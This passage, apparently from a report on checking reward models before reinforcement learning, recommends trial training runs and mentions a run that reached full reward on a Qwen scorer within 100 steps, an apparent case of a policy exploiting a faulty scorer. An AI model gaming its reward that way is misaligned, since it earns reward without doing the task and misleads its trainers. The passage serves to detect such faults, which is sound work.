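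Tiwari and colleagues recommend testing a scorer with a trial run of reinforcement learning before deploying it. The run with the Qwen scorer reached full reward within 100 training steps, so a short trial can be enough to expose a serious fault. A trial that finds no fault is less conclusive, because Gao and colleagues' standardized step scores still looked fine after two passes over the data but failed by the fifth.

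No published study appears to have run the full set of checks on a reward model used for a large language model, or measured how often each one catches a wrong substitution. The evidence for the loop search and the comparison with a one-step picker comes from small grid worlds with simulated preferences. The case for the constant, the increasing function and the discount factor rests mainly on mathematics.
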